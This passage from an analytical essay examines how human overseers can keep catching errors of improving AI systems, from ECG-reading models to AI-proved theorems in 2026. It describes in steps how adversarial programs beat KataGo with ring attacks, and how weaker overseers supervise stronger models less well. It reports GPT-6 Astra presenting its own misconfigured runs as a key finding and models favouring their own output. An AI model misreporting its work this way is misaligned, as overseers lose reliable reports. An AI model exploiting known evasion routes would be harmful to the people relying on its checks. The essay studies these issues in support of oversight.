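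People can become more accurate without catching more of an AI's errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who got written explanations followed correct advice more often (74.6% against 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0%), though that difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy rose because they deferred more to a system that was usually right. In both groups, d was about 0.4 and f was about 0.3, so participants did worse than if they had accepted every answer.

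*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among 308 people answering difficult factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. But links to sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A source gives the reader evidence from outside the model, and a contradiction shows even a reader who doesn't know the answer that something is wrong.

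*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. This helps explain the mixed results. If a model gives a long proof that a number is divisible by 7, a reader can do the division. If it highlights part of an ECG as a possible sign of valve disease, a cardiologist can check this only by reading the ECG, which is the original task. A Vanderbilt University summary of a review of 45 studies (2026) warns that explanations can lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

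Feedback may help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Berger and colleagues found that when people got both explanations and feedback on the right answers, the combination tended to outperform the better of the two by 0.3 standard deviations. When people got explanations without feedback, it fell short by 0.31. The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Feedback could still help, because people who see outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

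An explanation comes with a particular output, whereas a cardiologist already knows what she learned last year when she reads an ECG. The poor record of explanations is therefore only indirect evidence against premise 4. None of these experiments taught reviewers what researchers had extracted from a system and then measured how many of the system's errors the reviewers caught.

### When the reviewer learns the system's mistakes

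Two doctors who each misread 10% of ECGs will both misread a given ECG only 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent. If one learned everything from the other, they may both misread the same 10%, in which case the second doctor catches none of the first's mistakes. In the same way, people trained by a model may share its errors and fail to catch them when they check its work.

Suppose a cardiologist catches a fraction d₀ of EchoNext's errors before she takes a course on its patterns. The course teaches her to read some ECGs as the model does, and as a result she now shares a fraction q of its mistakes. She can't catch those, so if she is as good as before at catching the rest,

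d = (1 − q)d₀.

In the example where the system is 80% accurate, d₀ is 0.5 and f is 0.05, the expert's corrections stop helping once she shares 60% of the system's mistakes.

But the course should also lower f, because some correct outputs that used to look odd to her will make sense. Suppose the system is 95% accurate, she comes to share 40% of its mistakes, and f falls from 0.05 to 0.02. She then catches only 30% of the errors, down from 50%, yet final accuracy rises from 92.75% to 94.6%. The hospital might call the course a success on that basis, even though the course has made oversight worse if a missed error does ten times the harm of a wrong override. In 1,000 cases, missed errors rise from 25 to 35 and wrong overrides fall from 47.5 to 19, so total harm rises from 297.5 units to 369.

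If f had fallen to 0.01, accuracy would have reached 95.55%, better than the system alone, though the weighted harm would still have been higher than before the course. A reviewer who learned to agree with everything would have scored exactly 95%. A test of premise 4 therefore has to measure d and f separately, because a reviewer's accuracy can rise when they stop trying to catch the system's errors.

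AI advice can have a similar effect to such a course. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), Fügener and colleagues studied "unique human knowledge", which people have and an AI does not. This is H−M in the terms of the AlphaZero study, and it is the knowledge an overseer needs most. People who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and they lost some of this knowledge. In simulations based on the experiments, groups with AI advice were much less effective than groups without it, because their members no longer corrected one another's mistakes. Fügener and colleagues suggested personalising the advice to preserve the differences between people.

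People are also bad at noticing when two opinions share a source. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two separate assessments behind the AI's advice, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications. Both came from the same model, and by design the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. When the assessments agreed, participants who could see them overrode 25% of the wrong advice, while those who couldn't overrode 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference. A cardiologist who has learned EchoNext's patterns could make the same mistake by treating her agreement with its score as independent confirmation.

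Berger and colleagues point out that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements reliably produces better results than either alone. This is another reason for a cardiologist to record her reading before she sees the score, but doing so helps only if her training hasn't already taught her to make the model's mistakes. Practice on cases with scan results reduces that risk.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

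People who are much weaker than a system can sometimes find errors that it misses. The clearest case comes from Go, where a player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat the Go program KataGo. An attacking program builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to save the ring in time and loses the whole ring.

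One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. The same player won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. Winning this way required some ordinary Go skill, because the attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Beating KataGo didn't require great skill, though. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the programs that beat it do so by exploiting one weakness, and are otherwise poor at Go and lose easily to amateurs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that amateurs easily learn to recognise these ring shapes and that people can easily tell beginners how to defend against the attack. Many players could presumably have seen that such a ring was in danger long before 2022, but they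 had no reason to build one because they didn't know KataGo would fail to detect the danger.

The human wins therefore depended on knowing something about the game that the program had not learned, and on knowing where the program failed. An overseer needs both kinds of knowledge. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on an unusual kind of case that makes up 1% of the total. On those cases, a reviewer needs a ratio d/f of only 0.67. The reviewer with d = 0.5 and f = 0.05 raises accuracy on them from 40% to 68%. Reviewing only those cases raises overall accuracy from 99% to 99.28%, whereas reviewing every case with the same skill would lower it to 94.55%.

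For premise 4, this means that teaching should cover the system's failures as well as its knowledge. Finding those failures can take a lot of resources. The researchers discovered the ring attack by training programs against a frozen copy of KataGo, playing as many games as their resources allowed, with a clear winner each time. They could also create the dangerous positions deliberately, whereas a cardiologist has to wait for the right patient. A hospital could search its archive for kinds of ECG on which EchoNext often disagrees with the scan, but it would find only failures that affect patients who had scans.

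Developers can try to remove a weakness once people find it, which would make that part of the overseer's knowledge obsolete. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The resulting programs defended well against the original attacker, but a newly trained one still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily before each move. A different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when it searched less.
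- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81% of its games against the final version at a moderate level of search, although training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.
- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. It lost to ring attacks too.

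The new attacks varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues write that these differences look subtle to people and hardly change how difficult the attack is to stop, but they were enough to defeat programs trained on earlier versions. A player who had memorised the first attack as a fixed sequence of moves might also have failed to recognise the new versions, while one who understood why a surrounded ring dies could see the danger in each.

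## What remains of oversight as the system pulls ahead

The researchers who beat KataGo trained their attackers against a frozen copy of it. Overseers of a deployed system rarely have that advantage. Premise 5 is that extraction keeps helping overseers as the system improves. Delay is an obvious obstacle. AlphaZero dates from 2017, but the concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from it appeared in a preprint only in 2023 and in a journal only in 2025.

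Developers now replace their leading models within months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Willison, 2026) and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version, less than 11 weeks later, on 17 November. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes Claude Fable 5 as Anthropic's latest model when it returned to use on 1 July. Willison's 3 September post already mentions Fable 5.1, and by mid-November *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was reviewing the next version. If AlphaZero had been replaced at OpenAI's pace, it would have had more than 25 successors before anyone taught one of its new concepts to a grandmaster.

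Models' abilities can also change within a few months. In spring 2026, the strategy video game Slay the Spire was hard for even the best models to beat. By October, they won more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The AlphaZero dates overstate how long extraction has to take, because nobody worked on it for all six years. The results are also still useful, since a good chess plan from 2017 is still good. New versions of a model probably share much of their knowledge with the old ones, and a medical tool that needs a regulator's clearance, such as EchoNext, is likely to change less often than a chatbot. But overseers also need to know where a particular version fails, and that knowledge goes out of date much faster.

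### A simple model of falling behind

Some invented numbers illustrate how growth and delay affect what experts know. Let a system hold 100 units of relevant knowledge, of which its overseers hold 60, and let the overseers learn 10 more units a year. If the system gains 20 units a year, then after t years the overseers hold a share of

(60 + 10t) / (100 + 20t).

If the system's knowledge grows by 30% a year instead, they hold

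(60 + 10t) / (100 × 1.3ᵗ).

| Years from now | Share held if the system gains 20 units a year | Share held if the system grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 55% | 30% |
| 10 | 53% | 12% |
| 20 | 52% | 1% |

If the system gains the same amount of knowledge each year, the share of its knowledge that the overseers have tends towards 50%, because they learn half as fast. If the system's knowledge grows by a fixed percentage instead, that share tends towards zero, because the overseers add the same amount each year while the system adds more and more. Even with steady gains, the amount the overseers don't know rises from 40 units to 90 in five years.

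The table assumes that nobody forgets anything. If the overseers forget a tenth of what they know each year, they can never hold more than 100 units, because at that level they forget as much as they learn. After five years of steady gains by the system, their share would be 38%, and it would eventually fall to nothing in this case too.

Delay separately limits what experts can learn from the system. Suppose the knowledge in the system grows by 30% a year and researchers take six years to extract each addition. Even experts who absorbed the extracted knowledge instantly would have only what the system contained six years earlier, which is 1/1.3⁶, or 21%, of what it contains now. They could do better only by finding things out for themselves.

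Nobody can count units of knowledge in a real field, so these figures are not forecasts. In some fields, the system may run out of things to learn. An ECG, for example, records limited information about the heart, and no model can extract more. If the system's knowledge levelled off at 150 units, overseers who forgot nothing would catch up within nine years.

### Where the errors are

How much of a field people understand matters less than whether they understand the cases the system gets wrong. If a system makes 100 errors a year and 80 of them involve patients with pacemakers, a doctor whose knowledge covers 55% of the field evenly might be able to judge about 55 of the errors. A doctor who knows only 30% of the field, but everything relevant to pacemakers, could judge at least 80.

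Measuring how much of the system's knowledge people share can even mislead them. The system's mistakes come from gaps or errors in its knowledge. An amateur Go player has only a tiny part of KataGo's knowledge of the game, yet can see that a surrounded ring of stones is about to die when KataGo fails to detect this. To catch such mistakes, an overseer needs knowledge or evidence that the system lacks.

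As the system improves, this kind of knowledge becomes harder to keep up to date. Developers fix the errors that people report, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones nobody has noticed. As errors also become rarer, the formula for when overriding helps requires a more selective reviewer. Some of the remaining errors will be in cases that confuse doctors and the system equally, where a doctor's objection is weak evidence that the system is wrong.

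However, people can update a list of a system's failures faster than they can learn a field. If a hospital tested each new version of EchoNext on its own archive before adopting it, its cardiologists would have a short list of failures to learn instead of a course. They would still need to be good at reading ECGs to use the list.

### Can people learn everything a machine knows?

The model of knowledge shares also assumes that people can learn anything the system knows if they have enough time. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) considers the possibility that they can't. People could learn some of the concepts that only the machine has (M−H in the AlphaZero study's terms) with effort, a good translation or a clear explanation. Others, which the paper calls alien concepts, might shape the machine's behaviour and yet be impossible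 to express in human terms. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, researchers can't extract the part of its knowledge that matters most.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that there are few such concepts, an idea they call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, a person with concise explanations, memory aids and other tools might be able to understand whatever an AI system understands. They offer no arguments that the conjecture is true, but ask other researchers to state it precisely and then prove or refute it.

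Even the strong form of the conjecture would not be enough for oversight, because it assumes people have as much time as they need. An old laptop can in principle run any program that a supercomputer can, but it might take centuries. A cardiologist has a few minutes for each ECG and perhaps two hours a week to study.

Some knowledge may be impossible to teach even if no part of it is alien to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, saying that people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter description that lets them reproduce the observations or predict new ones. EchoNext might add up 5,000 tiny irregularities in an ECG, each of which barely changes the score. A cardiologist could understand any one of them, but if no short description covers them all, nobody can teach the whole set.

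A cardiologist may not need the whole explanation, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation depends on its purpose, and that a rough one may be enough for monitoring a system even if it is not enough to guarantee how the system behaves. If 20 of the 5,000 irregularities accounted for most of the worst errors, she could learn those 20.

Olah expects machine concepts to become gradually harder for people to learn, with no sudden limit. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, he stressed that he could only speculate, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. He had found unfamiliar abstractions even in ordinary vision models, and had learned a lot from them about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could still understand Go programs with effort. As models improve further, he expects their abstractions to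 take more and more work to learn, but to be extremely useful to anyone who learns them.

Rising effort would have a large effect on the knowledge-share model. If a unit takes 10% longer to learn each year, the overseers learn 10 units in the first year, about 9.1 in the second and about 8.3 in the third. They will never learn more than 110 further units in total, so their share tends towards zero even if the system makes only steady gains.

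### World models and policies

Some people think the limit depends on the kind of knowledge. A world model describes how part of the world behaves, such as how a narrowed valve affects the heart. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A useful neural network will always contain more than its users understand, but with a world model, people may be able to keep the parts they understand, discard the rest and still know enough to act well. Human science has always worked with such simplified models.

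This is much harder with a policy. The rules of Go are a complete world model of the game, and anyone can learn them in an afternoon, but the best policy for playing can be far better than any that people understand. A player who kept only the parts of KataGo's policy that he understood would be much weaker than KataGo.

On this view, EchoNext is a promising case because it estimates whether a patient has a disease and leaves the next step to a doctor. A coding agent that decides which of a thousand files to change, and in what order, is much less promising. The division isn't clear-cut, though, because models that predict protein sequences are also models of the world, and Amodei says people often can't understand the patterns these models use.

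Discarding what people can't understand also works better for microscope AI than for the weaker proposal. With microscope AI, people act only on the knowledge they have understood, so what they discard affects nobody. Under the weaker proposal, the system is deployed and keeps using everything it has learned. If researchers teach cardiologists half of what EchoNext has learned, the other half still affects every patient's score, and the cardiologists have to judge that score without understanding that half.

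### When judging is easier than producing

An overseer doesn't always need to keep up with the system, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take many divisions, but checking that 83 and 97 do takes only one multiplication. As the numbers get longer, finding the factors by known methods gets harder much faster than checking them does. A person with a calculator can therefore check the work of a system that is vastly better at finding factors, and will still be able to when the next version improves.

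For tasks like this, premise 5 holds without any extraction. Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction, because a computer can check a proof that no person has understood. But this advantage comes from the task, and improving the system doesn't extend it to other tasks. EchoNext gives only a score, which contains nothing comparable to the two factors, and a better version would do the same.

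Many tasks fall between these extremes. An engineer can test whether a program gives the right answer for a thousand inputs, but the tests won't reveal a security flaw that nobody thought to test for. As the system's work becomes more complex, easy checks may cover less of what can go wrong.

### Using AI to extract and teach

AI systems could also speed up extraction and teaching. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability, in which AI does much of the interpreting, as one of six approaches in their field. If a system's knowledge grows by 30% a year and extraction is delayed by six years, experts can learn at most 21% of its current knowledge. If automated interpretability cut that delay to three months, the limit would rise to 94%.

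Experts would still have to learn it, and they don't learn faster just because the system does. Suppose AI tutors doubled the overseers' learning from 10 units a year to 20. If the system also gained 20 units a year, the overseers would remain 40 units behind, and their share would rise to 80% in five years. If the system instead grew 30% a year, they would hold 43% after five years, compared with 30% without the tutors, but they would still fall to 30% about two and a half years later. Existing evidence doesn't support even a doubling. The Turkish students with a guided tutor did no better on their exam than those with textbooks, and the undergraduates who used AI to study an unfamiliar topic scored only a few points higher.

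A profession can also divide up the work. Ten cardiologists who each study a different part of what EchoNext has learned will cover more than ten who take the same course. Hospitals already refer difficult cases to specialists. But somebody first has to notice that a case is difficult, and the doctor on duty can't tell that from a low score.

AI could also do the overseeing, with people supervising the AI overseer. Hubinger thought such assistance might let people keep up with models they could no longer interpret alone. However, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that weaker models supervise stronger ones less successfully as the gap widens. If the overseer is equally strong, people have to decide whether to trust it, which is the problem they started with.

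AI may help most by working out what people should learn. It could search the archive for each new version's failures, group them by what the patients have in common, and choose practice cases from each group. A cardiologist could check the groups against the scans without trusting the AI that made them.

### An uneven gap

A system may far outperform people at one task and do worse than them at another, even within the same job. Scientific research is a good place to look for such differences, because AI now does a lot of it and researchers have started to test the parts that are hardest to grade.

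*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% after discussion and the removal of preferences they were not confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%.

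Even that 60% may have been luck. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would score that high about one time in 25. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so if all of them had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been roughly even. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, performed near chance.

The test favours people because it treats human preferences as the correct answers. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* also objected that people seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used very few tokens and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which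 the two proposals addressed different research questions.

Models do much better at designing experiments, and in *TasteVal* (2026) the best model beat human experts at it. If both results are right, models can design good experiments and still be poor judges of which project is worth doing. A laboratory could then let models design its experiments and leave the choice of projects to people.

Tests in other fields disagree about where people still have an advantage. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in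 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. *IdeaTaste* measures resemblance to what people did, so a proposal that was better than anything published would score badly. Still, an organisation that relied on the first study would leave the choice of questions to people, while one that relied on the second might leave them the methods, so each organisation has to find out which is true of its own work.

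In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks its employees regularly perform, including graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to staff, with 100% meaning that a model could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

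In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person could catch this mistake without being as good as GPT-6 Astra at mathematics or programming. They would only need to wonder why so many answers were blank and know that a low limit can cut a model off. Extraction is supposed to preserve this kind of domain understanding, although in this case people already had it.

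Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points within weeks while OpenAI's gained none. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a bad sign for any plan to have a model review its own work, and another reason to keep people as judges.

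The gap between two models also varies by domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 on the same index and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In software engineering the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. A company could therefore have Fable 5.1 check code that GPT-6 Astra wrote, even though Fable 5.1 is the weaker model overall. But if the two models trained on similar data, they likely learned some of the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the code is correct.

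The way organisations use AI systems also puts people's remaining advantages at risk. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has also partly automated that step in its daily work. This is sensible, and a bad chart does little harm, but employees who stop making charts get less practice at the skill they would use to notice a misleading one. If a hospital handed over each task as soon as the system matched its doctors, their competence would begin to decline just as the system's errors became harder to find. To avoid this, the hospital would have to keep its doctors practising some tasks that the system already does better.

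## Mathematics in 2026: proofs checked before they are understood

In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. Mathematicians had an advantage over cardiologists because a computer can check a proof that nobody has understood. Mathematics that year is therefore a good test of what experts are still needed for once correctness is settled.

### How a computer checks a proof

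A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from what came before. Lean, the one behind most of the results described here, requires someone to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, uses the example of the theorem that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. The usual proof starts from the assumption that such a fraction exists, written in lowest terms as a/b. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is even too. But a fraction in lowest terms can't have even numbers on both top and bottom, so no such fraction exists.

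In Lean, each of these steps must rest on a definition, an earlier step or a theorem already in Lean's library. A small core program called the kernel then applies fixed logical rules to check that the step follows. The kernel only manipulates symbols, so it works the same way whatever the theorem is about. In Friedman's screenshot, Lean marks an error at the line stating that a and b share no factor. The claim is true, but Lean did not accept the reason given for it. Lean can therefore reject a proof even when the theorem is true. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms unless the kernel has a bug, and the kernel is short enough for people to inspect.

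Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he hasn't convinced himself that they are true. Hardwig would have found his belief rational, but Friedman still can't say why any of the theorems holds.

A Lean proof is closely related to a computer program, and a program can run correctly for years even when the people who maintain it can't explain how it works. In the 1980s, Letovsky recorded programmers thinking aloud to study how they come to understand code. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he hopes that research on this will help mathematicians with AI-written proofs.

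### Generating, verifying and digesting

People, too, can check a proof without understanding it. In 1985 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, then a new graduate student, spent many hours on a handwritten proof of the switching lemma, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He understood the lemma only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. He gave up on fully understanding several other famous proofs, all written by people, and trusted that somebody else had read them.

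Fields medallist Terence Tao divides the work on a proof into three stages: generating it (finding the proof), verifying it (checking that it is correct) and digesting it (working out why it succeeds, how it relates to existing knowledge and what else the method can do). A mathematician who spent five years on a problem usually did much of the digesting while finding the proof. AI has made generating much faster and Lean has done the same for verifying, so digesting is now often a separate job that begins after the theorem has been proved.

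How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, cites the essay to show that mathematicians held this view before machines became good at proofs, and didn't invent it to console themselves. But he doesn't think theorems are only a means to understanding. If an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be glad to know the answer, but would consider the work unfinished until he understood why it was true.

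### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. Where it isn't zero, points very close together end up in different places. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points end up in the same place, however far apart they started, and another map of the same kind can undo the first.

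In July 2026, researchers using Anthropic's Fable model found a map of three-dimensional space that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the whole formula in three lines. The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can do arithmetic with fractions can check that the three points map to the same place. For example, the third output coordinate is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at (1, −3/2, 13/2) is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

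The check takes minutes. It confirms that all the nonconstant terms in the Jacobian cancel but doesn't show why, so the formula looks like what Tao calls a "massive miracle". By his count, the Jacobian of a map this complicated could have 1,329 such terms. The map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total.

Others then found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it for readers who know little of the geometry involved. He tried to leave as few surprising steps as he could, though a few remain. He replaced three-dimensional space with an equivalent shape inside a five-dimensional one, and looked for a map that sends nearby points of that shape to different places but some distant points to the same place. A reader who follows the explanation is much better placed to look for other counterexamples, or to judge whether the two-dimensional case, which is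 still open, might fail in a similar way.

About two weeks later, Tao wrote *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026) about another AI-assisted result. The HRT conjecture was that if a signal that fades away is copied with shifts in time and pitch, no finite set of those copies, at whatever strengths, can cancel out completely. Four mathematicians found a signal for which 12 copies do. Tao compared this with earlier proofs that three copies can never cancel, and that no finite number can if all the shifts lie on a regular grid. In the counterexample, 11 of the 12 shifts lie on such a grid, so the conjecture fails only just outside the cases where it was known to hold. Tao also praised the four mathematicians for writing the final arguments by hand, with a readable overview and separate numerical checks.

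### An alien proof in three weeks

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by anyone yet. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can approximate the solution even slightly better than a standard method does. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

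Lean had certified the proof, but Moshkovitz found it nearly unreadable on the first evening. It relied on a strange new recursive construction, cited irrelevant work and didn't explain how it avoided known impossibility results. She had to ask an AI model to assemble some of the main claims from different parts of the paper. She then studied it with GPT-6 Astra and leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. About three weeks after the release, she gave two whiteboard talks on it and probably understood it as well as anyone, according to Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic*.

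This is encouraging for premise 2, that a system holds knowledge people can extract, and premise 3, that experts can learn it. Moshkovitz learned the construction even though she called it "alien". But few people were better prepared for this proof, and a proof sets out all its steps, even if badly, while EchoNext's score comes without any.

If the effort took four people a full month, and each of 700 papers needed as much, the total would be about 230 person-years. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000. Together they could finish in under two weeks if any of them could read any paper. In practice, only a handful of specialists can read each one, and they must also be willing to spend a month explaining someone else's theorem.

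### VP ≠ VNP, a day later

For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A 20-by-20 table has more than two million trillion such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

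Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's shows that for an n-by-n table the number of steps must be at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c, once n is large. A polynomial such as nᵏ is the same as 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for any fixed k, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, which leaves an enormous range for the true answer.

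Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that no human mathematician had checked the paper when Anthropic posted it. Within a day, experts could outline how the proof works. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it splits the problem into two cases and settles one by diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. A large research programme had set out to attack the problem with algebraic geometry, but the proof uses essentially none, and Fortnow couldn't say what this means for the programme. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that there was probably an explanation of how the proof avoids a known obstacle, but that he didn't yet know how to give it.

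The two also disagreed about what comes next. VP ≠ VNP is a simpler relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% and would not rule out a proof within days. Fortnow thinks P versus NP is still far out of reach for both people and machines, because formulas built from addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computers. For example, trying random numbers is enough to test whether such a formula is always zero, but the corresponding question about logic circuits is believed to be very hard. Their disagreement is about how far the method extends, which Lean can't settle by confirming the theorem.

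On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the smallest total length. The algorithm makes no random choices and takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had tried for decades to find one that did both. They write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal human input. The three verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. They could have posted the model's output within hours and left everyone else to decipher it, as OpenAI had largely done in October.

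Few results get this much care, because new ones keep arriving. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recounts that his dinner guests on 24 November were still trying to take in VP ≠ VNP when OpenAI posted another proof, which settles how fast the work of multiplying tables of numbers must grow as the tables get larger. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, already felt like last week's news.

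### The medallists' declaration

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be good markers of progress because nobody could solve one without a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until it fitted in a textbook. If AI companies treat these problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions, the solutions may arrive without that process. The medallists fear that a mass of true-or-false answers will "destroy fertile ground" and stop mathematicians from passing ideas to one another. They also say AI could speed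 up real mathematical study.

Thurston had seen something similar happen without AI. In his 1994 essay he described proving a series of striking theorems, as a young man, about structures called foliations. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he would leave little to prove. He had given them answers, but they also wanted ways of thinking about the subject. He later put far more effort into explaining his work.

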